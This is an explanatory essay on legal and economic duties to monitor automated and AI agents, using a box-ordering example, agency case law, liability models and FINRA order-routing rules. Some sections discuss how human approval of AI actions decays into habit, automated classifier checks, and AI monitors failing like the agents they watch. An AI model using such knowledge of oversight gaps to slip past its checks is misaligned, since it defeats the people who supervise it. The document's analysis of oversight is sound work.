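# Who must monitor an automated agent when no one reviews each action

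## What it means to let an agent act without reviewing each action

An automated agent is software that takes actions with outside effects, such as placing an order or sending a payment, for a person or firm that does not have to review each action first. Some agents follow fixed rules, and banks, traders and shops have used these for decades. Others run on AI models and choose their own steps toward a goal. UNCITRAL, the United Nations commission on trade law, bases its definition of an automated system on the lack of review that both kinds share. *Liability for AI Agents* (Herbosch, 2025) describes AI agents as systems that work with minimal or no human oversight, but also includes those that people partly supervise.

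Suppose a small manufacturer uses such a program to keep its packing room stocked. One night the firm runs low on cardboard boxes and needs 100 more, but the program orders 10,000. The supplier's website accepts the order, the firm's bank sends the payment, and a truck leaves at six in the morning. Nobody at the firm sees the order until the boxes arrive.

The manufacturer is the principal, the party on whose behalf the agent acts. It is also the deployer, because it put the program to work and set its task and limits. If a purchasing company ran the program for the manufacturer, that company would be the deployer instead. The company that built the program, or the AI model inside it, is the provider. The bank is a gatekeeper, an intermediary through which the agent's actions must pass. The supplier is the counterparty. Each of them had some chance to stop the order for 10,000 boxes. The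 manufacturer could have capped the order size, and the provider could have built in a warning. The bank saw a payment a hundred times the usual size, and the supplier had the manufacturer's order history.

Mistakes like this are an old worry. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) cites the legal scholar Margaret Radin's remark that computers do not know when you typed 1000 but meant 100, and adds that powerful language models now cast doubt on it. A good model might well flag an order for 10,000 boxes but still make other mistakes. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) mentions both the fear that an agent will order a thousand pizzas and a journalist's experience with an OpenAI agent that spent $31 on a dozen eggs. A check on quantity would not have caught the high price, because a dozen is a normal number of eggs to buy.

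### Whose action, whose loss, whose job to watch

When the boxes arrive, people will ask whose fault it was, and that question runs several others together.

One question is attribution, or whether the order counts as the manufacturer's. If it does, there is a contract for 10,000 boxes, or at least the basis for one. Who ultimately bears the loss is a separate question of liability. The manufacturer might pay the supplier and then recover the money from the provider under their contract, or the supplier might agree to take the boxes back. FKKS, a US law firm, expects many early disputes over AI agents to be between businesses and vendors, each trying to pass the loss to the other. It also notes that contracts between them do not bind consumers or regulators. California's AB 316, in force since January 1, 2026, also concerns liability. It bars a defendant who developed, modified or used an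 AI system from arguing in defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. This provision does not itself require anyone to monitor the system.

A monitoring duty is an obligation, in law or in a contract, to look out for wrong actions and respond to them. It need not follow the other two. The bank ordered no boxes, yet it may have had to query the payment. A regulator may penalize a firm for having no controls even if nothing went wrong. Conversely, the manufacturer probably owes nobody a duty to check its own box orders, though it bears the loss if it doesn't. Monitoring duties can also arise indirectly. As FKKS point out, a court in a negligence case may examine whether a company took reasonable care in monitoring an agent's output, and a vendor may make human oversight a condition of its contract.

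The person harmed may have had no way to monitor the system. Herbosch contrasts a driver who chooses to use an autonomous car with a hospital patient who does not know that an AI system is involved in their treatment. Both may have a claim if harmed, but only the driver had any say over whether the system ran.

### Where checking can happen

A pre-set limit is a ceiling or block that someone fixes in advance and software enforces before the agent acts. A cap of 1,000 boxes per order would have stopped the order for 10,000 even though everyone was asleep. But a limit stops only what someone thought to prohibit. This cap would allow an order for 900 boxes, an order for the right number in the wrong size, or, unless another limit covers the night's total, a hundred separate orders of 100. It would also block a genuine order for 10,000 before Christmas, so someone needs the power to lift it.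 Parties other than the deployer can set limits too. Desai and Riedl put much of their trust in APIs, the interfaces through which one company's software sends requests to another's. A supplier whose interface refuses any order above 1,000 boxes has set a limit for every customer's agent.

Per-action review, in which a person checks each order before it goes out, can catch errors that nobody foresaw, such as a wrong size. But it requires a reviewer with the time and knowledge to judge, and it uses up the time the agent was supposed to save. A manager who approves two hundred orders every morning will likely start approving them by habit. Kolt raises a deeper difficulty, drawn from the legal scholars Crootof, Kaminski and Price, that it is somewhat circular to rely on people to monitor systems meant to do better than people. For some decisions, such as an investment adviser's, there may be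 no standard by which anyone could judge them at the time. This circularity seems a serious problem for expert work but much less of one for ordering boxes, where anyone in the packing room could see that 10,000 is wrong but would have to look at every order to find that one.

Live monitoring means watching the agent's actions as they happen, with a way to stop it. It suits errors that repeat. If the agent orders 100 boxes every minute, someone watching the running total can halt it after ten orders. But a single order for 10,000 goes through before anyone can react, although a quick call to the supplier might still cancel it. Live monitoring is also weak because agents may act faster and in greater numbers than people can follow. Kolt describes research on using other AI agents as monitors and warns that these can fail in the same ways as the agents they watch. Stopping an agent can cause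 problems too, since a packing room whose purchasing agent is off will eventually run out of boxes.

Periodic review examines many past actions together, such as a quarter's worth of orders. It can reveal patterns that no single order shows, such as an agent paying 4 percent too much every time or repeatedly choosing one supplier for no good reason. A reviewer who saw those orders one at a time would probably have approved them all. Periodic review comes too late to prevent the order for 10,000 boxes, though perhaps in time to return them and certainly in time to fix the program. As Kolt observes, monitoring identifies problems but does not by itself prevent or penalize them. Human agents are a partial exception, since they may take more care when they expect an audit. A program with fixed rules places the same order whether or not it will be audited.

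### The agency law behind the cases

Long before software existed, people sent others to buy things for them, and courts developed agency law to decide what followed when the buyer made a mistake. The standard summary in the United States is the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006). Under it, agency arises when one person agrees to have another act on their behalf and subject to their control, and the other person consents. We can apply these rules by imagining a human buyer, Anna, in the program's place.

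Anna has actual authority to do whatever she reasonably believes the firm wants her to do, based on what it has told or shown her. Instructions always leave gaps. In an example from Desai and Riedl, a boss gives an assistant an urgent document at 3 p.m. and wants it in a city 250 miles away by 9 the next morning. The assistant picks a $150 courier although others charge $100 and $75. The boss never mentioned price, but given the hurry, the choice was likely within the assistant's authority. "Keep us in boxes" would likewise cover an order for 120 boxes, but probably not one for 10,000.

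FKKS apply this to AI agents. A user's commands and settings would be evidence of express authority, and implied authority might arise if the user has repeatedly let the agent do a kind of task without intervening. On that reading, a firm's habit of not reviewing the agent's actions is evidence of what it allowed. Under the doctrine of ratification, a principal that knowingly keeps the benefit of an unauthorized act may also have authorized it after the fact, so a manufacturer that finds the 10,000 boxes and starts packing with them has weakened its own case.

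Apparent authority protects a third party who reasonably believes that an agent has authority, provided the belief can be traced to something the principal said or did. The agent's own assurances are not enough. DeMott's *Agency Law in Cyberspace* illustrates the rule with two cases. In *Kidd v. Thomas A. Edison, Inc.* (1917), a record company sent an agent to hire singers for promotional recitals and told him, but not the singers, to promise payment only out of each recital's revenue. He promised ordinary unconditional fees. The singers had no reason to suspect such an unusual restriction, so it did not protect the company. In *CSX Transportation v. Recovery Express* (2006), a man with an e-mail address at a company's domain bought scrap railcars with a check for $115,757.36, which bounced. The seller sued the company and lost, because an e-mail address shows some connection with a company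 but not the power to commit it to a large purchase.

If the manufacturer tells Anna never to order more than 1,000 boxes but doesn't tell the supplier, her order for 10,000 may still bind the firm. Anna has exceeded her actual authority and is answerable to the firm for that, but the supplier can still demand payment. The instruction affects only what Anna owes the firm, while software that blocks orders over the limit before they are sent also protects the firm against the supplier, because the supplier never receives the order.

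The supplier's protection is limited, though, and this limit is where agency law comes closest to requiring the other side to watch the agent. New York courts often say that whoever deals with an agent does so at their peril and must find out how far the agent's authority goes. New York Appellate Digest (2026) reports a May 2026 appellate ruling that quotes this maxim in a dispute over loan documents. In practice the duty is narrower. Under the Second Circuit's *FDIC As Conservator for Crossland Federal Savings Bank v. Providence College* (1997), which applied New York law, a third party relying on apparent authority has to inquire only if the circumstances give it reason to, the transaction is extraordinary, or the transaction's novelty suggests a danger of fraud.

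That case shows how much a counterparty can overlook. A college's vice president for business affairs signed a guaranty of up to $621,000 for loans to two construction companies that were removing asbestos from the campus. The bank never asked the college whether he had the authority to sign it. For later loans, the bank also accepted guaranties from the college's director of physical plant, one of them with no upper limit. The trial judge held the college to the vice president's signature, but the Second Circuit reversed. The judges accepted that his title suggested authority over money, but they found it very odd for a nonprofit college to guarantee an outside company's debts, including future ones. The bank's own loan officer could not recall having seen it before. The test was whether the transaction was of a kind that this college, or institutions like it, normally engage in. By contrast,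 in a 2024 decision on the New York Courts website, the judges found nothing extraordinary in a contract for marketing services and so found no duty to ask.

English judges start from the opposite position but reach a similar result. Bergson (2026), in *Tacking fraud*, reads the recent cases as imposing no general duty to inquire into an agent's authority. A third party must inquire only when it has reason to believe that the agent lacks authority, as the Court of Appeal confirmed in *Giwa v JNFX* in 2025. A sufficiently unusual deal can be reason enough. In the Privy Council's *East Asia Company Ltd v PT Satria Tirtatama Energindo* (2019), an appeal from Bermuda, a director had signed away his company's only asset, and the buyer could not rely on his apparent authority without inquiring further.

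"Duty" is a slightly misleading word here, because nobody sues the supplier for failing to ask; the supplier just loses the right to hold the firm to the order. The rule also protects the firm unevenly. A supplier that has shipped it 100 boxes a month for years has good reason to question an order for 10,000, but one that has never heard of the firm may find the same order ordinary.

### Why software fits only by analogy

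Anna is a person and the purchasing program is not. That matters because, under the Restatement, only a person can be an agent. DeMott draws the consequence: a program cannot hold rights or owe obligations, so in law it is an instrument of whoever uses it, like a typewriter or a fax machine. If it malfunctions, even in a way that neither its designer nor its user expected, the user is in the same position as with any other faulty tool. Kolt finds the same view in the Restatement's official commentary and calls it the apparent consensus, though the commentary limits itself to computer programs "at present". (DeMott was the Restatement's reporter, so these are not really two independent opinions.)

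Treating the program as a tool is harder on the deployer than agency law would be. If Anna orders 10,000 boxes, the firm can argue that she had neither actual nor apparent authority and that the order was not the firm's. The firm can't make that argument when its program places the order, which looks more like the firm's own typing error.

Some scholars would rather treat sophisticated programs as legal agents. An article in Communications of the ACM argues that this would protect both the people who use such programs and the people who deal with them, by giving them a well-developed body of law to draw on. Kolt quotes the legal scholar Simon Chesterman, who objects that agency law frees the principal from responsibility exactly when the agent exceeds its authority. This objection is hard to answer, because a supplier that cannot hold the firm to Anna's order can at least pursue Anna, but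 if a program placed the order, the supplier would have no one else to pursue.

Much of the recent work borrows from agency law without applying it directly. Desai and Riedl use it as a list of harms that engineers can design against. It is useful partly because it considers the third parties an agent deals with, and *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) finds that computer science has given them too little thought. Some concepts from agency law fit AI systems poorly. Actual authority depends on what the agent reasonably believes, and what an AI system believes, if anything, is disputed. The nearest substitute is probably what a reasonable reader would think the deployer's instructions and settings permit.

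The comparison between human and automated agents is weakest on the reason principals can leave human agents unsupervised. Kolt cites an argument by the law-and-economics scholars Easterbrook and Fischel that an agent's legal duties replace supervision in advance with deterrence, much as the criminal law punishes bank robbers instead of searching everyone who enters a bank. The firm can leave Anna unsupervised because she could lose her job or face a lawsuit. A purchasing program has no job or money to lose, and the threat of a penalty changes its behavior only if someone has built that threat into its design. Deterrence still works on the deployer, the provider, the bank and the supplier, but it can only make them set limits, review orders or monitor the program.

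## When review of each action pays, and who should do the checking

A firm pays for each check on its agent even when the check finds nothing, so it has to compare the price of checking with the loss that checking is likely to prevent. Where two parties could each run a check, someone has to decide whether one or both should. Economists worked out much of the answer decades ago with drivers and cyclists in mind. Their answer applies fairly well to software, with some exceptions that matter a good deal for AI agents.

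### The price of a look

Suppose a clerk at the box manufacturer takes 30 seconds to look over one of the purchasing program's orders and costs the firm $40 an hour. Each look then costs about $0.33. Call this c. Let p be the chance that an order is wrong, q the share of wrong orders the clerk catches, and h the harm a wrong order does if it goes out. Without review, each order carries an expected loss of p·h. With review, the firm pays c every time and still suffers the errors the clerk misses, for an expected cost of c + p(1 − q)h. Review is the cheaper option when

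c < p·q·h

If one order in 500 is wrong (p = 0.2%) and the clerk catches 90 percent of the wrong ones, checking an order is worth the $0.33 it costs only when more than about $185 is at stake.

The harm from a wrong order, h, can differ a lot from the order's price. If the supplier will take back $2,000 worth of boxes for a $50 fee, h is $50 and the order isn't worth checking. A $30 order for the wrong labels, however, might spoil a $5,000 shipment. The inequality also leaves out the cost of good orders that the clerk holds up by mistake. If the clerk delays 1 percent of good orders and each delay costs $20, review costs about $0.20 more per order and the threshold rises to almost $300.

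Since p and h vary from order to order, the clerk can check some orders and skip the rest. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) suggests choosing which actions to review by whether they are reversible, how far their effects reach, how much they cost, how confident the agent is and whether it has done this kind of thing before. Low confidence and unfamiliar tasks are signs of a high p, while irreversibility, wide effects and high cost are signs of a high h. The guide would also have a person approve every irreversible action, including every purchase. That seems too strict, because on the figures above, checking a $20 order saves less than four cents.

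Irreversible actions may be rare. For *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, sampled nearly a million tool calls, which are single steps such as running a program or sending a message. Only 0.8 percent appeared irreversible. However, Claude classified the calls, and about half of them came from software engineering. An agent that only buys things would surely have a higher share of irreversible actions.

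### How often to look back

Some faults, such as an outdated price list that makes the program overpay, repeat on every order until someone notices. For these faults, the firm has to decide how often to check the whole record.

Let k be the cost of one such check, f the rate at which new faults begin (per day) and L the loss per day while a fault lasts. Checking every T days costs k/T a day. A fault is equally likely to begin at any moment between two checks, so on average it runs for T/2 days and costs L·T/2. The total cost per day is

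k/T + f·L·T/2

Longer intervals shrink the first term and enlarge the second. The total is lowest where its derivative, −k/T² + f·L/2, equals zero, which gives

T = √(2k/(f·L))

With k = $50, a new fault about every 100 days (f = 0.01) and L = $1,000, T is √10, or about three days. Checks and losses together then cost the firm about $32 a day. Weekly checks would raise that to $42 and daily checks to $55, so the firm can tolerate being somewhat off the best interval, but monthly checks would raise it to about $152.

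The interval shrinks with the square root of the daily loss, so a tenfold increase in that loss, to $10,000, shortens the interval only from three days to one. At the rate Knight Capital lost money in 2012, roughly $10 million a minute, the interval would be a little over a minute, and software would have to do the checking.

The formula assumes that a check always finds a fault. If each check finds it only half the time, the average fault runs for 1.5T days instead of 0.5T, and the best interval falls to under two days.

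### Two parties who could each prevent the loss

In these examples, the firm that ran the program also bore the loss, so it had a strong reason to choose its checks well. The problem is harder when an error harms the other side.

Suppose the boxes carry the manufacturer's logo, and the program sends a large order that the manufacturer never wanted and refuses to pay for. The supplier has printed $10,000 worth of boxes that nobody else will buy. The chance of this in a given year is 4 percent. For $100 a year the manufacturer can install a limit that cuts the chance to 1 percent. For $20 a year the supplier can query odd-looking orders, which halves the remaining chance.

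| Who takes care | Cost of care | Chance of loss | Expected loss | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | $0 | 4% | $400 | $400 |
| Manufacturer's limit only | $100 | 1% | $100 | $200 |
| Supplier's check only | $20 | 2% | $200 | $220 |
| Both | $120 | 0.5% | $50 | $170 |

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi popularized the idea of the least-cost avoider, the party that can avoid an accident more cheaply. Shavell's *Liability for Accidents* (2005) explains that the idea assumes either party's care is enough by itself to prevent the accident. Neither party's care is enough here, so although the supplier looks like the least-cost avoider at $20 against $100, leaving the job to the supplier alone costs $220, more than the limit alone and much more than using both.

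Even where that assumption holds, courts can pick the wrong party. In *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947), Judge Learned Hand wrote that liability depends on whether the burden of a precaution is less than the probability of the accident times the loss. This is the review threshold with q set at 100 percent. A barge had broken loose in New York Harbor and sunk after another company's crew adjusted its mooring lines badly. Hand applied the formula to the barge's owner, one of the injured parties, because an attendant on board could have prevented the sinking for less than the expected loss.

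Most courts and scholars apply Hand's formula to the defendant, but Feldman and Frost (1998), in *A Simple Model of Efficient Tort Liability Rules*, show that this can lead the party with the higher cost to take the precaution. Suppose the expected loss is $100, and the defendant could prevent it for $30 or the victim for $25. The defendant spends $30 to avoid liability, and the victim, knowing this, spends nothing. Calabresi and Jon Hirschoff proposed reversing the test, so that the defendant pays for the loss unless prevention made sense for the victim. That gives the right answer here, but the wrong one when both precautions are worthwhile and the victim's is more expensive. To get both cases right, a court has to compare the two costs directly.

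When both kinds of care help, the value of one depends on the other. The supplier's check saves $200 a year if the manufacturer has no limit, but only $50 if it has one. If the check costs $60, it is worth doing only for customers without limits, and a supplier usually cannot tell which customers those are.

### What each liability rule leads them to do

The totals show what would be best for the two firms together. What they actually do depends on who pays when something goes wrong. Shavell (2002), in *Economic Analysis of Accident Law*, works through an example of the same form, and his reasoning gives these results for the boxes:

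| Rule | Manufacturer installs limit? | Supplier checks? | Manufacturer's cost | Supplier's cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No liability | No | Yes | $0 | $220 | $220 |
| Strict liability | Yes | No | $200 | $0 | $200 |
| Strict liability with a defense of contributory negligence | Yes | Yes | $150 | $20 | $170 |
| Negligence | Yes | Yes | $100 | $70 | $170 |

If the manufacturer has no liability, it gains nothing from a limit. The supplier bears every loss, so it spends $20 to reduce its expected loss from $400 to $200. Under strict liability, the manufacturer pays for every loss, however careful it was, so a $100 limit saves it $300. But the supplier then has no reason to check anything, because it expects full compensation.

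A defense of contributory negligence changes that by making the supplier bear its own loss if it failed to take due care, meaning the care a court would expect of it. With the limit in place, skipping the check would expose the supplier to an expected loss of $100, so it spends $20 on the check. The manufacturer still pays for whatever gets through and keeps its limit. Agency law works in much the same way, since a supplier who ignores a suspicious order cannot hold the firm to that order. Under a negligence rule, the manufacturer pays only if it had no limit. It installs one for $100 to escape an expected liability of $200, and the supplier, which now bears the remaining losses, checks to reduce them.

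Brown (1973), in *Toward an Economic Theory of Liability*, first established that rules of these last two kinds can lead both sides to take the right care. The proof requires courts to set due care at the right level, so they need to know what each side's precautions cost and how well those precautions work together. Under strict liability alone, a court only has to measure the harm. Negligence may also be hard to apply to agents. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) points out that negligence in English law requires foreseeable harm, and that a user may be unable to foresee any one of the hundreds of decisions an agent makes after a single instruction. The paper predicts that this difficulty will shrink as the risks become better known. It already seems small for the boxes, since the manufacturer can know that some orders will be wrong without knowing which ones.

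The two rules that reach $170 differ in who bears the last $50 of expected loss, and this affects how many agents people run. Suppose a program is worth $120 a year to the manufacturer. Under negligence, the manufacturer pays $100 and runs the program, although the two firms' combined costs are $170. Under strict liability with the defense, it would pay $150 and leave the program off. Shavell shows that negligence leads injurers to do too much of the risky activity, because they don't pay for the harm that remains after due care. Strict liability with the defense leads victims to do too much of their own activity, because they don't bear that remaining harm. No liability rule based only on care can fix both problems. Since another thousand orders cost an agent's deployer almost nothing, the problem with negligence is probably the more serious one here.

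Firms that deal with each other regularly can also bargain. With no liability, the supplier's yearly cost would fall from $220 to $70 if the manufacturer installed the limit, so the supplier could offer to pay the $100 for it and still save money. Strangers who meet once on a website are unlikely to make such a deal.

Brown's result also assumes that each side predicts the other correctly. If the manufacturer drops its limit because it assumes suppliers always query odd orders, while the supplier stops querying because it assumes business customers have limits, the expected cost goes back to $400. A plain negligence rule also gives the supplier a reason to take less care if it thinks its customers are careless, because it expects them to compensate it. Shavell notes that adding the defense of contributory negligence can help in such cases.

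One side's care may also make care easier or harder for the other. If a manufacturer tells suppliers what its program may order, their checks take less time. Under a proposal for certified delegation, agents would carry proof of their authority for this purpose. *A Neglected Interdependency in Liability Theory* finds that strict liability with the defense no longer works well when the injurer's care affects the other side's care in this way. This is probably because the manufacturer pays for the losses but not for the supplier's time, so it has too little reason to save that time.

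### When approval becomes a habit

It is generous to assume that reviewers catch 90 percent of dangerous actions. Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for writing and running software, used to ask the user's permission for each action by default. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97 percent of these requests. Most commands are harmless, so the approval rate alone proves little. The company also hired 1,053 testers for a coding exercise and, partway through each session, replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6 percent) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests.

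At a catch rate of 13.6 percent, the clerk's review is worth its cost only above about $1,200. At 5 percent, it is worth its cost only above $3,300. But people who approve by habit are quick. A two-second glance costs about two cents, so even at a 5 percent catch rate it is worth having above roughly $220, although it lets 95 percent of the wrong orders through. Passing the review threshold means only that a check is better than none.

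Anthropic's automated check, a separate AI classifier, blocked 89 percent of the same dangerous commands. In 800 cases it blocked a command that the tester had approved, and in 6 cases the reverse happened. *Shall We Approve?* (2026), which tests another automated approver for coding agents, reports a cost of about $0.02 per task and a median wait of 3.2 seconds per approval. Combining that cost with the 89 percent catch rate and the same error rate as before gives a threshold of about $11. This is only a rough estimate, because the cost and the catch rate come from different systems.

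Anthropic was defending a change to its own product, and its testers had no stake in the code, which may have made them careless. But they knew it was an evaluation, and the danger was obvious. The drop over a session is harder to dismiss. Since August 2026 the automated check has been the default for new sessions on several of the company's plans, though Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. People can also review carefully when the question deserves it. Claude Code's users rejected 39 percent of the plans it proposed, compared with 3 percent of single requests. For the manufacturer, this suggests showing the clerk one purchasing plan for the week instead of two hundred orders.

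A firm can measure whether its approvals work. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) argues that if approvals are a formality, the agent is in effect more autonomous than the firm's policy states. It recommends recording how long reviewers take and how often they edit or reject a proposal, and inserting wrong proposals that software blocks before they can do damage. Inserting wrong proposals measures q directly.

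Many users no longer approve each action. In Anthropic's February 2026 figures, new users let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in about 20 percent of sessions, and users with 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40 percent. By the summer, a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission requests switched off. Yet experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns (stretches of work by the agent), compared with 5 percent for beginners. Anthropic concludes that experienced users move from approving each action to watching the agent work, and that rules requiring a person to approve every action would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer.

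*SWE-chat* (2026), a study of real coding sessions, found that users interrupted Claude Code in 3.5 to 5.2 percent of turns, while the agent stopped to ask for clarification in only about 3 percent. This is less reassuring than Anthropic's finding that the agent stopped more often than users stopped it. An interruption isn't always supervision, either. In Anthropic's sample, 32 percent of interruptions supplied missing context or corrections, but 17 percent came because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Programmers' habits may also be a poor guide for a purchasing department, because programmers can test code before they release it and nobody can test a payment that way.

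### Shared errors and deployers who cannot pay

The two-party example assumes that the supplier's check and the limit catch different errors, so that the check halves the risk the limit leaves. If both rely on the same AI model, they may miss the same errors. When the check catches only orders that the limit would have stopped anyway, the chance of a loss stays at 1 percent, and having both costs $220, $20 more than the limit alone.

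Who should check also depends on whether many agents share the same fault. Suppose 1,000 firms use the same purchasing program, and a fault in it costs each of them $1,000 a day. If each firm checks for itself every three days, it bears about $32 a day in checks and losses. If the provider checks for all of them, L becomes $1 million. Even at $5,000 a check, the formula then gives a daily check, for a total of $10 a day per firm. But the provider bears none of the losses unless a contract or a liability rule passes them on, so it may not check. It would also miss faults in one firm's own settings.

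Liability gives a deployer little reason to take care if it couldn't pay the damages, which Shavell calls the judgment-proof problem. Suppose the manufacturer would go bankrupt after paying $2,000. Under strict liability, if the supplier doesn't check, the manufacturer's expected liability is $80 without the limit and $20 with it, so it won't spend $100 on the limit to save $60. Negligence works a little better. If the manufacturer can pay $6,000 and the supplier checks, it would install the limit under negligence, because that removes its entire expected liability of $120. Under strict liability with the defense, it wouldn't, because the limit would remove only $90 of that liability.

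When one party at fault cannot pay, the victim may not be able to collect the rest from a richer one. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), a study with mock jurors, includes a practice case in which a company offering an AI system bears 30 percent of the fault and its penniless user bears 70 percent. Under proportionate liability, each pays only its own share, so the victim recovers 30 percent of the damages. In the study's version of contributory negligence, a victim with even 1 percent of the fault gets nothing. Rules that require a limit or insurance before the agent starts avoid some of these problems because they apply before any damage occurs.

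### Whether monitoring can keep up

Kolt doubts that monitoring will be enough. Even with human agents it is never complete, because watching everything costs too much and the principal often lacks the skill it hired the agent for. AI agents are harder still to monitor because they are fast and numerous, may get tasks such as running an online shop, where good performance is hard to judge, and can take steps that nobody would have predicted. Kolt warns that if people use other AI agents to do the monitoring and come to trust the arrangement, any failure could do widespread and lasting damage.

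Scale alone does not change whether review pays, because ten times as many orders cost ten times as much to review and the review prevents ten times as much harm. But it can be hard to find enough reviewers. At 30 seconds an order, one clerk can review 960 in an eight-hour day, so an agent that places 10,000 a day would need eleven clerks. Automated checks largely remove that constraint, and the Anthropic experiment suggests that they can also be much better than tired people, at least at checking plainly dangerous commands.

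Opacity is the more serious problem. When nobody can judge a decision at the time, q is low for every kind of checker, so adding reviewers won't help. Pre-set limits still work, since people can cap an agent's spending without understanding why it spends. Periodic review may work too, for example once there is a year of an investment agent's results to judge.

Kolt also notes that AI agents are in some ways easier to observe than people. Developers can have them record everything they do, read their written intermediate reasoning, and run experiments on them that would be impossible with human employees. *Acting with AI* (2026) proposes a liability framework that would treat inadequate or selectively kept logs as evidence of a defective design. It would also let courts shift the burden of proof to whoever was best placed to preserve the logs. A manufacturer with no record of how its program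 came to order 10,000 boxes might then have to prove that it had been careful, although the burden of proving carelessness would normally fall on the supplier.

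## Brokers that route orders automatically: periodic review in place of order-by-order review

US stockbrokers have let software act for their customers for more than thirty years, and regulators have worked out in some detail how brokers must check it. When a customer presses "buy" in a trading app, the broker's software decides where to send the order, which might be an exchange, a private trading system or a wholesaler (a firm that trades against retail orders from its own account). Seventeen exchanges now trade listed US stocks, about twice as many as in 2005, according to Mondaq's *From Rigid Routing To Best Execution*. Prices can differ slightly between venues, and customers see only the price they got.

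The box manufacturer ran its own program and bore most of the losses. In order routing, the broker is the deployer and the customer is the principal, so the broker decides how much to spend on checking, while the customer bears the cost of a bad route. The broker may even profit from a bad route, because many wholesalers pay brokers to send them orders, a practice called payment for order flow.

### From checking orders to checking the router

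A broker owes its customers a duty of best execution, set out in the US mainly in *5310. Best Execution and Interpositioning*, a rule of the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the brokerage industry's self-regulatory body. The broker must use "reasonable diligence" to find the best market for a security and trade there, so that the customer's price is as favorable as possible under prevailing conditions. Whether a broker was diligent depends on factors such as the size of the order, the volatility of the security and the number of markets checked. Because the duty is one of care, a broker that searched sensibly but missed a better price has not necessarily breached it. FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 15-46*, from 2015, traces the duty partly to an agent's duty of loyalty, part of the same body of law that would govern Anna, the manufacturer's human buyer.

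A person on an order desk could once meet this duty one order at a time, but that became impractical as volumes grew. At 30 seconds an order, a broker with a million orders a day would need more than a thousand clerks, whose work would cost more than it saved. For example, if one order in ten could have got a price a cent better on 100 shares, a perfect check would save an average of $0.10 an order and cost $0.33. The price would also often have moved before the clerk finished checking.

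The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees FINRA, addressed this in a September 1996 release on order handling. As FINRA recounts it, a broker with a large volume of small orders need not decide separately where to send each one, but must "regularly and rigorously" examine the quality of execution its customers would likely get at different venues. The SEC also warned that automatic execution at the best publicly quoted price might not be enough, since some venues offered better prices.

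That warning was at issue in *Newton v. Merrill Lynch*, which the federal appeals court for the Third Circuit decided in 1998. Investors complained that three dealers had automatically filled their orders at the best public quote when better prices were sometimes available on private trading systems. The trial judge ruled for the dealers without a trial. The appeals court reversed because a jury could find that the better prices had been reasonably available and that the dealers should have looked for them. On this view, a practice that was diligent when a broker adopted it can become careless as technology improves.

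The investors' victory was of limited use because in 2001 the same court refused to let them sue as a class. One reason was that someone would have had to examine the circumstances of hundreds of millions of trades, which was as impractical for judges as for brokers. A customer who has lost a dollar won't sue alone, so most of the protection has to come from the brokers' own reviews and from regulators who examine those reviews.

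In April 2001 the NASD, FINRA's predecessor, issued Notice to Members 01-22, which gave brokers practical instructions for meeting the SEC's general standard. The notice covered quarterly reviews, comparison with competing markets and the position of brokers that pass their orders to another firm. A decade later the SEC (2011) published a proposal to move the NASD's best-execution rule into FINRA's rulebook as Rule 5310, and the new rule took effect in May 2012. According to the law firm Chapman, it codified the existing guidance on "regular and rigorous" review and replaced the "Three Quote Rule", which had required brokers to contact at least three dealers before filling certain orders in thinly quoted securities. For such securities, brokers must now have written procedures for finding the best market and document that they follow them. So even for these difficult orders, FINRA moved from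 a fixed check on each order toward a check on the broker's method.

### A quarterly review, worked through

A broker that routes orders automatically must conduct a regular and rigorous review of execution at least every quarter, unless it reviews execution order by order. It must review each security and each type of order separately. Order type matters because a venue that executes market orders well may execute limit orders poorly. A market order is an instruction to trade now at whatever price is available. A limit order sets the worst price the customer will accept, so it waits if that price or better isn't available, and may never trade.

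Suppose a broker sends all its orders in one stock to Venue A. Over a quarter, its customers place 20,000 market orders totaling 2 million shares, and 10,000 limit orders that can't be filled immediately. The broker takes Venue A's results from its own records. For Venue B, which it doesn't use, it can start from the monthly execution-quality statistics that SEC rules require trading venues to publish.

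| | Venue A (in use) | Venue B |
|---|---|---|
| Market orders: average improvement on the best quote | 1.2 cents a share | 1.0 cent a share |
| Market orders: filled at worse than the best quote | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Limit orders: filled | 52% | 61% |

Venue A saved customers $24,000 on market orders compared with the best quote, and Venue B would have saved them $20,000. The broker can keep sending market orders to Venue A unless speed or transaction costs make Venue B the better choice. For limit orders, Venue B looks clearly better because it might have filled 900 more of them.

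If the broker finds a material difference like this, it must change its routing or justify keeping it. It could redirect the limit orders to Venue B. It could justify keeping its routing if it found that comparable orders do equally well at both venues, and that Venue B's orders were easier to fill because customers there set their limits closer to the market price. It can't count the payments it receives from Venue A in that venue's favor. The rule doesn't expressly require a written justification, but FINRA's *Customer Order Handling* advises firms to be ready to explain their analysis and show evidence for it, which is hard to do without a written record.

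With quarterly reviews, a bad route that begins at a random time between reviews lasts about 45 days on average. FINRA tells firms to consider reviewing more often, and in 2015 it found that most firms that did so reviewed monthly. The formula for the best interval suggests that monthly reviews can be sensible. If a review costs $5,000, a new routing fault appears about every 100 days and each fault costs customers $1,000 a day, the best interval is about 32 days. The combined cost of reviews and customer losses is then about $317 a day with monthly reviews and $506 with quarterly ones. But the broker pays only for the reviews, so on cost alone it would choose the longest interval the rule allows.

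### When one broker passes its orders to another

Many small brokers, often called introducing brokers, open customers' accounts but send every order to a larger firm, which routes it to a venue or fills it itself. The larger firm would be the natural one to do all the checking, since it has the data and can spread the cost over many clients.

FINRA allows a small broker to delegate much of the work, but the broker keeps the duty. It may rely on the executing firm's regular and rigorous review if that firm has agreed to handle the orders as agent for the customers and fully discloses the statistical results and the reasoning behind them. The small broker must then periodically examine both the results and how the executing firm conducts the review. FINRA warned in 2015 that a broker violates the duty if it sends all its orders to another firm and neither examines that firm's review in this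 way nor conducts its own. The duty applies even if the broker has promised the orders in advance by contract.

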